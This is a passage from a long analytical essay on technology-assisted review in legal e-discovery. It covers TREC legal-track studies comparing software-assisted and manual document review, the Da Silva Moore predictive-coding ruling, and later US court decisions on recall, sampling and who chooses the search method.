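The people on the two teams read an average of 1.9 percent of the collection for each topic. The Waterloo team began with keyword searches and judged about 12,500 documents across the four topics, at 22 seconds each. They used these decisions to train a classifier originally built to filter spam, then judged about 50,000 documents in the order it ranked them, at three seconds each. That is 12 times the speed RAND considered close to a physical limit. It was possible partly because the screen showed plain text and a single keystroke recorded each decision. The four topics took 118 hours in all. Reading the whole collection once, at 25 documents an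 hour, would take more than 33,000 hours.

H5's staff instead wrote many narrow search queries, each meant to catch a few documents with hardly any false hits, and refined them by testing them on samples. So the study covers two methods that share little beyond skilled people working with software. Waterloo's team also read every document it submitted.

The average differences in precision and F1 were far too large to be due to chance. The average difference in recall was not statistically significant, and Grossman and Cormack considered the evidence on recall too weak for a firm conclusion. The teams had much higher recall than the professional reviewers on forecasts and document destruction, but recall did not differ significantly on the other three topics, and the reviewers' was slightly higher on two of those. The precision results are therefore the main support for the claim of "more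 effective" in the paper's title, but a party requesting documents cares more about recall.

### How fair the comparison was

Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams that took part in 2009, knowing that these two had the best results on their topics. This was a legitimate way to show that software-assisted review can be more accurate than manual review. They also adjusted their significance tests for having eleven teams to choose from, and the results remained significant. But the adjustment only accounts for luck and doesn't show what a lawyer could expect from an ordinary vendor. Roitblat and colleagues report that median recall in the 2008 legal track was only 21 percent, while H5 reached 62 percent on the topic it attempted.

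The reviewers' scores are projections from samples of the 836,165 documents, and a few decisions can strongly affect some of them. On Topic 201, the reviewers marked 603 sampled documents responsive, and 240 of those decisions stood after the appeals. That is 40 percent, but the projected precision is 5 percent because the sampled documents carry different weights. The organizers concentrated the sample on documents that the teams had disagreed about, so each sampled document from the rest of the collection represented many others, and a mistake on one counted many times.

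The sampling may also have helped the reviewers. The sample contained a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full collection, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Grossman and Cormack suggest that reviewers reading the whole collection would have been more tired and bored, and might have done worse.

The teams were still scored against human judgments, which were corrected only where a team appealed. Across the seven topics that year, teams appealed 2,976 of 49,285 decisions and won 89 percent of the appeals. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, break down the results by topic and by the reviewers' original decision, with success rates ranging from 53 to 99 percent, so the Topic Authorities did not simply grant every appeal. But if a reviewer rejected a responsive document that no team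 had found, no team had reason to appeal. The document then counted as irrelevant, which made every team's recall look higher than it was.

Grossman and Cormack point out that when a team overlooked a reviewer's mistake, the mistake became part of the standard and helped the reviewer's score, so the appeals did not favor the teams in every way. But the teams had the advantage of being able to ask the Topic Authority what counted, while the reviewers worked from written guidelines. However, the guidelines for Topic 202 named the transactions and companies that the team had to identify for itself. The teams' average F1 of 80 percent is well above the ceiling that Voorhees had suggested, probably because the teams were learning one lawyer's view of the request.

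### Mistakes or differences of opinion

If relevance is largely a matter of opinion, a reviewer who disagrees with the Topic Authority has not necessarily missed anything, so low recall is weaker evidence of reviewer error than it seems. The lawyer Ralph Losey calls this the "fuzzy lens problem" in e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), and says researchers disagree about its cause.

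Grossman and Cormack attribute most of the disagreement to human error. In the 2011 article, they examined 211 documents on Topics 204 and 207 that the professional reviewers had rejected and the Topic Authority had accepted. They classed 65 percent as plain mistakes. For example, one reviewer had rejected an email containing the words "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" when the request was for documents about shredding. Another 31 percent were departures from the guidelines, such as rejecting an automatic warning about a full mailbox, which the Topic Authority had accepted because it told the user to delete things. Only 4 percent seemed open to reasonable dispute.

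Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, repeated the exercise for all seven topics and included documents that reviewers had wrongly accepted. They thought the Topic Authority was clearly right in nearly 90 percent of the reversals they examined and clearly wrong in about 5 percent. Only about 5 percent were arguable, though they had expected most to be borderline.

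They also showed eleven e-discovery experts 25 drawings of the letter T and asked them to pick the ones that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Height and width differed by more than 5 percent in every drawing, so each had a right answer. The experts' accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent, and one pair agreed on only 12 percent of the letters. Disagreement among reviewers therefore does not prove that a question has no right answer.

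It doesn't prove the opposite for documents, either. Webber and his colleagues objected that the sample was biased, because teams appealed only the decisions they thought were indisputably wrong. A sample of successful appeals will contain few borderline documents. Grossman and Cormack acknowledged that they had chosen from a special group of documents and were not independent of the project. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for Topic 204. She reviewed again ten documents on which Cormack had questioned or rejected her ruling, this time without seeing the earlier decisions. She confirmed five rulings, reversed three and called two documents arguable. These were the ten most doubtful documents out of a hundred, so the results do not give her general error rate.

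Roitblat and colleagues quote the Topic Authorities of 2008, who explained that lawyers define responsiveness more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent, the risk of producing a document and how much they know about the case at the time. In a real review, the senior lawyer whose view counts works for the producing party. The firm counts a reviewer's departure from that view as an error, though the requesting party might well prefer the reviewer's interpretation.

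The 2011 article also prompted Webber to return to the TREC data in a workshop paper, *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review*, which Durusau (2011) pointed out to readers in *How accurate can manual review be?*. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, then tested whether better instructions would make reviewing more consistent. Two high-school students judged two batches of emails for Topic 204, each containing about 234 documents. They had only the one-sentence request for one batch and the Topic Authority's five-page guidelines for the other.

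Webber measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. With the longer instructions, one student's agreement with the official answers rose from 0.45 to 0.56, and the other's fell from 0.71 to 0.64. Neither change was statistically significant. The professional reviewers had scored 0.32 on the topic, but their figure covers all the documents, while the students mostly judged documents that teams had appealed.

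This experiment was small, with two students and one topic, and *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025) cites two other studies in which instructions did seem to affect how assessors behaved. But if Webber is right, carelessness is not the only problem with large review teams, because a senior lawyer may be unable to write down everything they understand about the request. Webber suggested that the lawyer may find it easier to convey that understanding to software through examples than to another person through instructions. This would help explain why a lawyer working with a classifier could outperform many hired readers.

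### Ordinary review and careful review

The studies support only the claim that some software-assisted processes, run by skilled people, matched or beat the ordinary practice of having large numbers of reviewers judge each document once. In a passage quoted by the e-discovery company CloudNine, the legal track organizers' overview of the 2011 results credits "several participants" with recall about as high as anyone could reasonably measure. The overview adds that the tools for estimating recall during a review still needed to become more accurate. A producing party cannot assume from these results that its own vendor's software will do as well.

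The studies also did not test careful expert reading, so they do not show that software is as good as it. The Verizon lawyers were working 16-hour days, and Roitblat and colleagues thought that few of them knew much about the business or the legal strategy when they started. People can be more consistent under better conditions. Webber cites a 2002 study by Eero Sormunen in which six master's students rejudged 2,772 TREC documents over six months, with a trial round, corrections and regular meetings. Their kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 among Voorhees's assessors and 0.15 to 0.24 among the Verizon reviews. This suggests that the low scores in the legal studies were partly due to how firms organized the work, although consistency is not the same as accuracy and few litigants could afford to review millions of documents at that pace.

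Cormack and Grossman (2017) report in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that a semi-automated process can do better than exhaustive review by experts, measured against an independent standard. They treat human decisions as imperfect evidence of relevance rather than as the truth, and their case study covers 401,960 emails. This goes further than the 2011 result, which concerned hired reviewers. Because Cormack and Grossman developed the method and made the original case for software, the finding would be more convincing if other researchers reproduced it in other collections.

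## Da Silva Moore: the first judicial approval

On February 24, 2012, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck relied on this research when he approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. He believed his opinion was the first by any court to do so. Magistrate judges handle disputes before trial, and a district judge can overturn their rulings. Two days before the opinion, the plaintiffs had asked the district judge, Andrew Carter, to overturn Peck's rulings, and Peck used part of the opinion to answer them.

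### Three million emails and a $200,000 limit

The five named plaintiffs had all worked for MSL. They alleged that a "glass ceiling" kept women in junior jobs, that MSL paid and promoted women less than comparable men, and that it had discriminated against women when it cut and reassigned staff in a reorganization that began in 2008. They also wanted to sue on behalf of MSL's other female public relations staff, but had not yet asked the court for permission.

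The plaintiffs had few documents of their own. In *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012), they pointed out that people suing for discrimination usually depend on circumstantial evidence and the employer holds nearly all of it. An incomplete search would therefore hurt them far more than it would hurt MSL.

MSL had about three million emails from some thirty people, including its president and most of its human resources staff. It proposed to train the software and then review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, or 1.3 percent of the collection, at $5 each, for a total of $200,000. In January 2012 Peck rejected the limit as a "pig in a poke". He said the stopping point had to depend on what the software found, and that 40,000 would be too few if it left out a large number of highly responsive documents. MSL kept the right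 to ask for a limit later.

### What the parties had agreed

Many blogs reported that Peck had ordered the parties to use predictive coding. He corrected them in the opinion's first footnote, explaining that the parties had agreed MSL could use it and he had ruled only on how. He traced the error to a press release from the plaintiffs' consultants, DOAR Litigation Consulting. But the release, which Peck later reprinted in full, described a method that "both the court and the parties" would adopt, so the mistake was probably made by people repeating the news. The plaintiffs added to the confusion when they told Carter that Peck had "ordered" the use of predictive coding.

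The record mostly supports Peck. At the first conference, in December 2011, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that MSL had oversimplified their position and that they had "multiple concerns" about how it planned to use the software. In January, DOAR's chief executive, Paul Neale, told Peck that the plaintiffs had "not taken issue with the use of predictive coding". Both sides then submitted plans that used it. The plaintiffs wanted two training rounds of 16,555 documents each, and MSL wanted up to seven rounds of at least 500. MSL's lawyers would have had to read 33,110 documents under the plaintiffs' plan, but as few as 3,500 for all seven rounds under their own.

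Still, the plaintiffs knew the judge's opinion when they negotiated. In October 2011, before the case reached him, Peck had published the article *Search, Forward*, in which he recommended the technology for suitable cases and told lawyers to treat the article itself as a sign of judicial approval. When MSL raised predictive coding at the first conference, he said its lawyers must have thought they had "died and went to Heaven" after drawing him as the judge. He retold the story at an online seminar in January, adding that the plaintiffs had then accepted the software, "whether because of that comment or otherwise". The law firm Carlton Fields described the plaintiffs as "strongly coaxed".

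Neale also told Peck that the technology "has to be proven out", and the plaintiffs submitted the joint protocol with a paragraph objecting to it "in its entirety". They had accepted predictive coding in principle, provided someone could show it was reliable, but never accepted MSL's version.

### The protocol

Peck first decided whose emails the software would search. The plaintiffs wanted to include seven men whose jobs they compared with their own, because these men's emails might show who received better assignments. Peck left them out of the first phase, saying that their emails would need a very different search and that the plaintiffs could question them in person instead. He also left out MSL's chief executive, who was in France and wrote mostly in French, and the managing directors of offices where no named plaintiff had worked.

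For the remaining emails, the protocol attached to Peck's opinion had five main steps:

1. MSL's lawyers code a random sample of 2,399 documents from the whole collection, a size chosen for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The sample provides a baseline for estimating recall and precision, and also goes into the seed set.
2. The lawyers add documents that they find with keywords and their own judgment. For example, they search for "training" together with Da Silva Moore's name and code the top fifty hits. They also code 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. Senior lawyers do all the coding for the seed set.
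3. The software ranks the collection, the lawyers code at least 500 of the documents it suggests, and the software retrains. They do this seven times. MSL may stop sooner if a round changes the number of documents predicted relevant by less than 5 percent and finds no new "hot" (highly relevant) ones.
4. The lawyers code a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software has rejected. The plaintiffs have five days to object, and MSL does not have to start its final review until the parties or the court have dealt with the objections.
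5. The lawyers read every document that the software predicts to be relevant and produce those that are relevant and not privileged. If there are more than 40,000 to read, MSL may ask the court to limit the review or make the plaintiffs pay for the excess.

During the first four steps, MSL shows the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers code, including the irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs can dispute any decision, and the judge rules if the two sides cannot agree.

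With seven rounds of the minimum size, these four steps involve reading about 12,300 documents, or 0.4 percent of the collection, not counting those that MSL found with its own searches. A lawyer would read every email before it went to the plaintiffs, but the software alone would exclude most of the rest.

Some of the numbers had little justification. MSL's side admitted to Peck that "There is no science to" the 5 percent rule. Neale objected that under a patent held by the vendor, Recommind, training should continue until the system reported that it had got things right. He also read the patent as implying that lawyers should review 10 to 35 percent of a collection, or roughly 300,000 to a million documents in this case. MSL replied that it was not prepared to read a million documents in a first phase and had worked out a cheaper procedure with Recommind. Peck accepted the seven rounds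 on the condition that he could order "another round or two or five or 500" if the software was still doing "weird things" after the seventh.

### Certifying a complete production

Peck was right to reject the plaintiffs' claim that Rule 26(g) required MSL's lawyers to certify their production as "complete and correct". But the plaintiffs also argued, more persuasively, that his approval gave MSL's lawyers "cover" to sign without properly checking the result. A lawyer who signs a response to a discovery request must still have made a reasonable inquiry, and one who has followed a protocol that a judge approved has an obvious defense if documents later turn out to be missing. Peck did not address this argument, though he left the plaintiffs free to challenge the results.

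### Whether a search method is expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if it rests on reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking this before a jury hears the expert. The plaintiffs wanted Peck to apply a similar check to MSL's method. He had heard from both sides' consultants at the February hearing, but none testified under oath or faced cross-examination.

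Other judges had given the plaintiffs some support. In *United States v. O'Keefe* (2008), Magistrate Judge John Facciola wrote that electronic searching was "clearly beyond the ken of a layman" and called for evidence that met Rule 702. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm wrote that a lawyer's unsupported assurance that a search had worked was of little value to a judge. Peck himself had quoted Facciola's remark in a 2009 opinion.

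Peck replied that Rule 702 and *Daubert* govern what a jury may hear at trial. MSL was going to hand over emails, not offer the software's output as scientific evidence. Whether a jury could see an email would depend on the email itself, for example whether it was hearsay, and not on how MSL had found it. If MSL wanted an expert to testify at trial about the results of the search, Rule 702 would apply.

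This argument is convincing for the documents the software finds, because anyone can read an email and judge it without knowing how the software ranked it, but less so for the documents it rejects, which were the plaintiffs' concern. Nobody can judge those by reading what MSL hands over, so the judge has to rely on somebody's claim that the method misses little, the kind of technical claim Facciola and Grimm had in mind. Peck showed that Rule 702 does not require a hearing on a search method, but a judge may still need expert evidence to decide whether the method is good enough.

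There is also a practical case against requiring such hearings, since a full hearing before every search would add to the cost of discovery, which the proportionality rule is meant to control. The plaintiffs could have asked for something simpler, as Peck said he would have put the consultants under oath if anyone had asked. His opinion also cited two published studies (the Verizon study and Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison), two days after the plaintiffs complained that he had taken notice of none. Neither study tested MSL's protocol, however, and he quoted Grossman and Cormack's warning that not all technology-assisted reviews "are created equal".

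### No pass mark for the final sample

In *Technology-Assisted Review*, a survey of the early rulings, Burns and Morton (2014) thought the plaintiffs' most reasonable objection was that they could not tell whether the method was reliable. Neale said MSL's plan had no agreed standard of relevance and did not explain how MSL would calculate accuracy or what result would count as success. The plaintiffs asked what would happen if twenty of the 2,399 rejected documents in the final sample turned out to be relevant.

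Twenty relevant documents in a sample of 2,399 is 0.8 percent. If the software had rejected nearly three million documents, it would have missed about 25,000 relevant ones at that rate. Recall would be 75 percent if MSL had found 75,000 relevant documents, but only 17 percent if it had found 5,000. The same sample could therefore come from a fairly good search or a very bad one.

Peck answered that it was too early to set a number. He first wanted to know how many relevant documents MSL would produce, what that would cost, and whether the case would grow into a class action. He also cared about what the missed documents contained. Missing a single "smoking gun" might mean retraining the software or trying another method, while missing several documents that added nothing to the case might not matter.

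But the parties could have agreed on a minimum recall in advance and reconsidered it if it cost too much to reach. The sample would also almost certainly miss a single important email, because it would contain only about one in every 1,250 rejected documents.

The delay also affected the training. At a hearing on May 7, the lawyers brought Peck disputed training documents one at a time (transcript, Southern District of New York, 2012). He ruled that an email about a hiring freeze was relevant and that one about a charity campaign was not, although it mentioned a plaintiff's maternity leave. The plaintiffs also wanted him to count a repetitive document with salary information as relevant. He said they could have it, but warned that the software would then find many more like it. If 200 of these ended up in the top 40,000, they might push out 200 documents that were more informative, depending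 on where he set the cut-off. He had not yet set it, so the plaintiffs had to choose training examples without knowing how many documents they would eventually get, and their lawyer asked for time to think.

The plaintiffs had predicted that without an agreed standard of relevance, the parties would argue about individual documents. Peck had replied that the requests defined relevance, and that perhaps only 5 percent of disagreements among reviewers came from close questions. He took that figure from Grossman and Cormack, who had studied reviewers trying to apply one lawyer's view of a request. The lawyers at the May hearing represented opposing sides, so there was no reason to expect them to agree as often.

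### Why Peck approved the method

Peck gave five reasons for his decision: the parties' agreement, the number of documents, the superiority of predictive coding to the available alternatives, the need for cost-effectiveness and proportionality, and the openness of MSL's process. He wrote that the agreement made the decision "relatively easy". If the requesting party had objected to the software altogether, the case would have been only slightly harder, because he would have asked what it wanted to use instead.

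Peck thought reading every email would cost too much. He compared keyword searching to the children's game "Go Fish", because the requesting party has to guess at words without seeing the other side's files. A search for Da Silva Moore's name alone returned 201,179 hits, which would have cost about $1 million to review at $5 each. Peck also wrote that statistics "clearly show" computerized searches to be at least as accurate as manual review. The studies were less clear than that, especially on recall. But nobody was offering to pay for careful reading of three million emails, so the software only had to compare well with methods that MSL could afford.

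In *Search, Forward*, Peck had written that he might be "less interested in the science behind the 'black box'" than in whether the software achieved reasonably high recall and precision. A judge can apply that test to any vendor's product without understanding the algorithm. But the test requires results, and in February 2012 there were none, so Peck could examine only the procedure: who would code the training documents, what the plaintiffs would see, and when they could object.

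Peck said that MSL's openness had made the method easier to approve and could reduce fears about the black box. It also let the plaintiffs catch coding mistakes before the software applied them to the whole collection. But training documents reveal little about the unread files. The final sample was the only direct check on those, and Peck had not said what result would be good enough.

### Carter's ruling and the attempt to remove Peck

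On April 13, 2012, the plaintiffs formally asked Peck to step down from the case. They argued that his article, his conference appearances and his acquaintance with Ralph Losey made him appear partial, though they did not accuse him of actual bias. Losey worked for MSL's law firm and had helped draft its protocol. He and Peck had spoken together on two panels at a trade conference about a week before the February hearing, and Recommind was one of the conference's 39 sponsors.

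Carter upheld the predictive coding rulings on April 26, before that motion was decided. He could overturn them only if they were "clearly erroneous or contrary to law", a hard standard for an objecting party to meet. According to the eDiscovery Daily Blog's *eDiscovery BREAKING Case Law* (2012), which quotes his opinion at length, the plaintiffs had warned that the protocol might miss 65 percent of the relevant documents. Carter thought it speculative to call the method unreliable at that stage. He treated the lack of a formal evidentiary hearing as a minor issue because Peck could still hold one, and added that no review tool "guarantees perfection".

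Carter also considered it immaterial how far the plaintiffs had consented, since they would take part in the process and the protocol contained "standards for measuring the reliability" of it. The claim about standards was only partly true, because the protocol provided for a measurement but did not say what result would be acceptable. He assured the plaintiffs that they could come back if they found they were missing relevant documents, but that would be hard to find out because they would not have seen those documents.

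A memo from the law firm Paul Weiss, *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), described the ruling as cautious and procedural. This seems right, since Carter had to decide only whether Peck had clearly erred, not whether the protocol was the best available.

Peck refused to step down on June 15. He held that the plaintiffs had waited too long, since they had known about his article since December. He also said that he had never discussed the case with Losey, had not known that Losey was working on it, and had taken no money from Recommind. Judge Carter agreed in his November *Order* (2012) that a fully informed observer would find no reason to remove Peck. Carter called it "undisputed" that the parties had agreed to predictive coding, although in April he had noted that the plaintiffs and Peck disagreed about how far that agreement went. The federal appeals court for the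 Second Circuit declined to intervene (*In re Monique Da Silva Moore, et al*, 2013).

On May 14, 2012, Peck halted MSL's review and production until Carter decided whether the case could expand, so that MSL would not do the work twice. A week earlier, the lawyers were still arguing over training documents. Both judges had therefore approved the method before anyone could draw the final sample. Law360's *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2011), a docket page with later updates, reports that the case ended in May 2016, when Publicis won approval for a $2.9 million settlement.

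## How the permission became routine

In *Da Silva Moore*, both sides accepted predictive coding in principle but disputed the details, so Peck's opinion did not settle whether a party could use the software when its opponent rejected it altogether. Over the next eight years, other judges had to decide that question. They also had to decide whether they could require an unwilling party to use the software, whether keyword searches could shrink the collection first, and whether a party could change methods partway through a review.

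### Using the software over an objection

On April 23, 2012, two months after Peck's opinion, Judge Chamblin of the circuit court in Loudoun County, Virginia, let Landow use predictive coding on its files about the collapsed hangars. Landow's opponents had argued that no program could adequately replace human reviewers. They demanded all responsive documents, "not just the 75%, or less" that the software might select (quoted in Burns and Morton).

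The 75 percent was Landow's own figure. Landow Aviation had told the court that reading everything would find about 60 percent of the relevant documents, keyword searching 20 percent and predictive coding 75 percent or more. These numbers make a poor comparison because the keyword figure came from Blair and Maron's experiment on the BART files, while the other two came from the 2009 TREC comparison, in which the predictive coding figure was the average for two of the best teams.

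Landow made a more useful promise about its own review. It would sample both the documents the software selected and those it rejected, and keep training the software until the samples showed a recall of at least 75 percent. Its lawyers pointed out that nobody had asked a party to sample what its human reviewers had rejected. Chamblin gave Landow 60 days to process the files and up to 60 more to produce them. He gave no reasons and set no minimum recall, but left the other parties free to complain later that the production was incomplete. *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016), on the blog eDiscovery Science, puts the recall and precision reported in the case at roughly 80 to 95 percent.

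The US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), faced the same question in *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner*. The IRS wanted all the data on two backup tapes and offered to let Dynamo claim privilege afterward. Dynamo called this a fishing expedition and asked to use predictive coding instead, which the IRS called "unproven technology". The law firm K&L Gates, in *Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding Despite Objection to "Unproven Technology"* (2014), reports that Dynamo's expert expected to review 200,000 to 400,000 documents for $80,000 to $85,000 with predictive coding, and 3.5 to 7 million documents for $500,000 to $550,000 under the IRS's approach. The second estimate is at most 16 cents a document, so it can't have included lawyers reading each one.

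Judge Buch sided with Dynamo in September 2014. He found it odd that anyone had asked him, since courts do not normally tell a party how to answer a discovery request. He wrote that he would not have decided whether a paralegal, a junior lawyer or a senior lawyer should review paper files, and he saw the choice between people and computers the same way. The analogy is imperfect because a paralegal and a senior lawyer would both read the documents, whereas the software determines which ones nobody reads. But Buch told the IRS that it could return to court if it had evidence that the production was incomplete.

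### What the IRS received

The IRS did return to court in June 2016. By then it had taken an unusually large part in the review. Its own staff had coded the 1,000 random documents used for training, a control set of another 1,000, and 1,200 more when the software performed badly. Dynamo had then given the IRS a table of the results it could expect at different cut-offs. eDiscovery Science reproduces the table.

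| Recall target | Documents to hand over | Responsive documents expected |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52,336 | 8,712 |
| 70% | 54,880 | 9,075 |
| 75% | 69,781 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 122,116 | 10,527 |
| 85% | 139,563 | 11,253 |
| 90% | 157,736 | 11,979 |
| 95% | 174,091 | 12,705 |

Raising the target from 75 to 80 percent added 52,335 documents, of which 726 were responsive. The IRS chose 95 percent anyway and received about 43 percent of the roughly 406,000 documents in the collection. It kept 5,796 and returned the rest.

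That was fewer than half of the 12,705 it had expected. If the original estimate of the total was right, recall was about 43 percent. But eDiscovery Science suggests that the IRS may have applied a looser standard when coding documents in training than when deciding which ones it could use, in which case the true total was also lower. The estimate was also fragile. Every figure in the right-hand column is a multiple of 363, which suggests that each responsive document in the control set stood for 363 in the collection, and that the whole table depended on about 37 of them.

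The IRS asked the court to order Dynamo to produce more documents containing certain search terms. Buch refused. According to K&L Gates' *Use of Predictive Coding was "Reasonable Inquiry"* (2016), he assumed for the sake of argument that recall was too low. He then said the IRS relied on two myths: that human review is the gold standard, and that the rules require a perfect response. The rules require a reasonable inquiry, which Dynamo had made.

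Buch also wrote that Dynamo's response was complete once it had produced whatever the algorithm marked as responsive. This is circular, because it uses the software's output to judge whether the software found enough. The IRS was a weak challenger because it had coded the training documents, picked the cut-off, and declined Dynamo's offer to let it code another 1,000 documents. A party excluded from the training might have had a better argument, but the ruling shows that a low recall figure may not be enough to reopen a search.

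### Who chooses the method

Buch's view matched a guideline that did more than any single ruling to make the software routine. Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, a set of recommendations from the Sedona Conference, holds that "Responding parties are best situated to evaluate the procedures, methodologies, and technologies" for preserving and producing their own electronic files. The principle applies to every search method, so a judge who follows it doesn't have to decide whether predictive coding is scientifically sound. The producing party chooses the method, and a requesting party that objects has to show that the search was inadequate.

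There are sensible reasons for this. The producing party knows its own systems and vocabulary and usually pays for the search, and its lawyer has to sign the response. But it also has the strongest interest in not finding documents that hurt its case. Principle 6 is based on the party's knowledge and does not address its temptation to choose a weak search method.

The principle also protects a party that does not want the software. Plaintiffs first tested this in *Kleen Products v. Packaging Corporation of America*, an antitrust suit against makers of containerboard, the material in cardboard boxes. They asked Magistrate Judge Nan Nolan to make the manufacturers redo their keyword search with predictive coding. The plaintiffs dropped the demand in August 2012 after several days of hearings, K&L Gates reports in *In Kleen Products Litigation, Parties Stipulate that Predictive Coding is Not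 Required* (2012). Nolan therefore never ruled on it. Peck later overstated the outcome by citing the case as one in which a court had refused to force the software on a party.

At the end of a hearing in October 2012, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery told both sides in *EORHB v. HOA Holdings*, a dispute involving the Hooters restaurant chain, to use predictive coding and share a vendor, or explain why they should not. Neither side had asked for this. The defendant agreed to use predictive coding. The plaintiffs had too few documents for it to save them money, and in May 2013 Laster let them review theirs in the traditional way.

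A judge could also apply pressure without giving an order. In *Chevron v. Donziger* (2013), the law firm Patton Boggs complained that a demand for its files was too burdensome. Judge Kaplan had urged the parties to consider whether predictive coding could reduce the work, but the firm addressed this only in a footnote. Kaplan inferred that a fuller answer would not have helped the firm, and rejected its complaint.

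Peck faced the question directly in *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016). Pauline Hyles, a Black employee of the city's finance department, alleged that the city had demoted her and given her job to a white man. Her lawyers wanted the city to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords, citing the cost and doubting that the two sides could cooperate on a seed set. The city's own salaried staff would do the reading, so the software would have saved it less than it would a client paying an outside firm by the hour. The manufacturers in *Kleen* had already spent more than $1 million on keyword searching, but New York had spent little or nothing, so no one could accuse Hyles of asking the city to do the work twice.

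Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper and better than keywords, and said he would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to order it. He wrote that the city did not have to use the best tool, as long as its results were reasonable and proportional. If Hyles could later show gaps in the production, the city might have to search again. Peck added that a time might come when it would be unreasonable to decline TAR, but that it had not come yet.

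Ten days later, a federal court in Pennsylvania limited the principle in *First Niagara Risk Management v. Folino*. According to a K&L Gates digest (2016), the court held that a party's freedom to choose its search method does not override proportionality. A producing party therefore cannot use Principle 6 to defend every search it chooses, although Hyles had to wait for the results before she could object.

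### Keywords before the software

Many companies run keyword searches first, discard every document without a hit, and apply the software only to the rest. This cuts the vendor's bill, but it also excludes the responsive documents that the keywords missed.

Judge Robert Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana approved this approach in April 2013 in *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*. Hundreds of patients were suing Biomet over its artificial hips. The company had used keywords to reduce 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, and removing duplicates left 2.5 million for predictive coding. The plaintiffs wanted Biomet to apply the software to all 19.5 million, with both sides training it.

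Biomet had tested the keywords by random sampling. It estimated, at 99 percent confidence, that between 1.37 and 2.47 percent of the original collection was responsive, as were between 0.55 and 1.33 percent of the documents the keywords had rejected. Miller concluded that going back would turn up "a comparatively modest number of documents", though the number seems less modest when the percentages are converted into documents.

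| | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents in all 19.5 million | 267,150 | 374,400 | 481,650 |
| Responsive documents in the 15.6 million rejected | 85,800 | 146,640 | 207,480 |

At the midpoints, the keywords had excluded about 39 percent of the responsive documents before the software was used. If the software then found 75 percent of the rest, a figure the plaintiffs had cited, the whole process would find only about 46 percent of all responsive documents. The counts include duplicates, so the number of distinct documents lost was probably smaller.

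Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) made this criticism soon after the ruling. Backstop calculated that the keywords had kept between 22 and 82 percent of the responsive documents. That range is too wide, because each end assumes that both samples were wrong by the full margin and in opposite directions. Backstop also sold predictive coding and mentioned its competitive prices in the same post. But its basic objection is correct, because Miller had relied on the elusion rate, and a low elusion rate does not mean high recall. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) also warned that he might have badly underestimated the loss.

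Miller's legal reasoning did not depend entirely on the arithmetic. He said he had to decide only whether Biomet had met its obligations, not which method was better. Biomet had already spent about $1.07 million and expected to spend a total of between $2 million and $3.25 million. Starting again would cost at least another $1 million. Given the importance of the case, he found that the likely benefit did not justify the expense, so the plaintiffs could have the extra search only if they paid for it.

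That balance looks less clear when the responsive documents among those rejected are counted. Biomet estimated that its vendor would charge about $2 million more to process the rejected documents. If the software found all 147,000 responsive ones, that would be about $14 each, plus the cost of lawyers' reading. Verizon's review for the Department of Justice had cost about $77 for each document it handed over. Miller might still have ruled for Biomet, but he would have had to explain why documents at that price were too expensive in a case of this size.

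The plaintiffs had warned Biomet not to start until a judicial panel decided whether to bring the cases together, and argued that it had spent its money at its own risk. Miller replied that Biomet had a duty to produce documents in the existing cases and should not be worse off for doing so. He suggested that the plaintiffs propose more keywords, but they had already declined such an offer because they did not know Biomet's terminology.

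Seven years later, Magistrate Judge Young Kim allowed the same sequence, search terms and then software, in *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020). The plaintiffs' own search terms had returned about 192,000 emails, or 1.3 million pages. The city wanted to review these with continuous active learning, in which software would re-rank the unread emails every 20 minutes. The plaintiffs wanted the city either to narrow the emails further with agreed search terms and produce the hits, or to run the software on everything it had collected, under a protocol agreed by both sides.

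Kim noted that fewer than 15 percent of the nine million pages collected had matched the plaintiffs' terms. He inferred that the collection contained few responsive documents and that the software would probably not have found many more in the discarded pages. A low hit rate is weak evidence for that, because search terms also miss documents that discuss the same subject in other words. His other reasons were stronger. The plaintiffs had written the search terms, the parties had spent nearly a year litigating over them, and the federal rules did not oblige the city to design its review with its opponents. He cited Principle 6 and denied the motion.

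### Changing methods partway through

Judges were less willing to allow technology-assisted review when a party had already agreed to another method. In *Progressive Casualty Insurance Company v. Delaney* (2014), the insurer Progressive was in a dispute with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had taken over a failed bank. The two sides agreed on search terms that reduced 1.8 million documents to 565,000. Progressive could either hand over all of these that were not privileged, or have people review them first and produce only the responsive ones. It chose to review them and hired eight contract lawyers.

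After a month, Progressive calculated that the job would take six to eight months. It stopped, bought predictive coding software and began training it without telling the FDIC or the court. One of its lawyers coded 3,430 documents. The software then selected 90,575 of the 565,000 documents, and Progressive estimated that these included 70.8 percent of the relevant ones. It proposed to hand over about 63,000 without anyone reading them and to check the other 27,000 for privilege.

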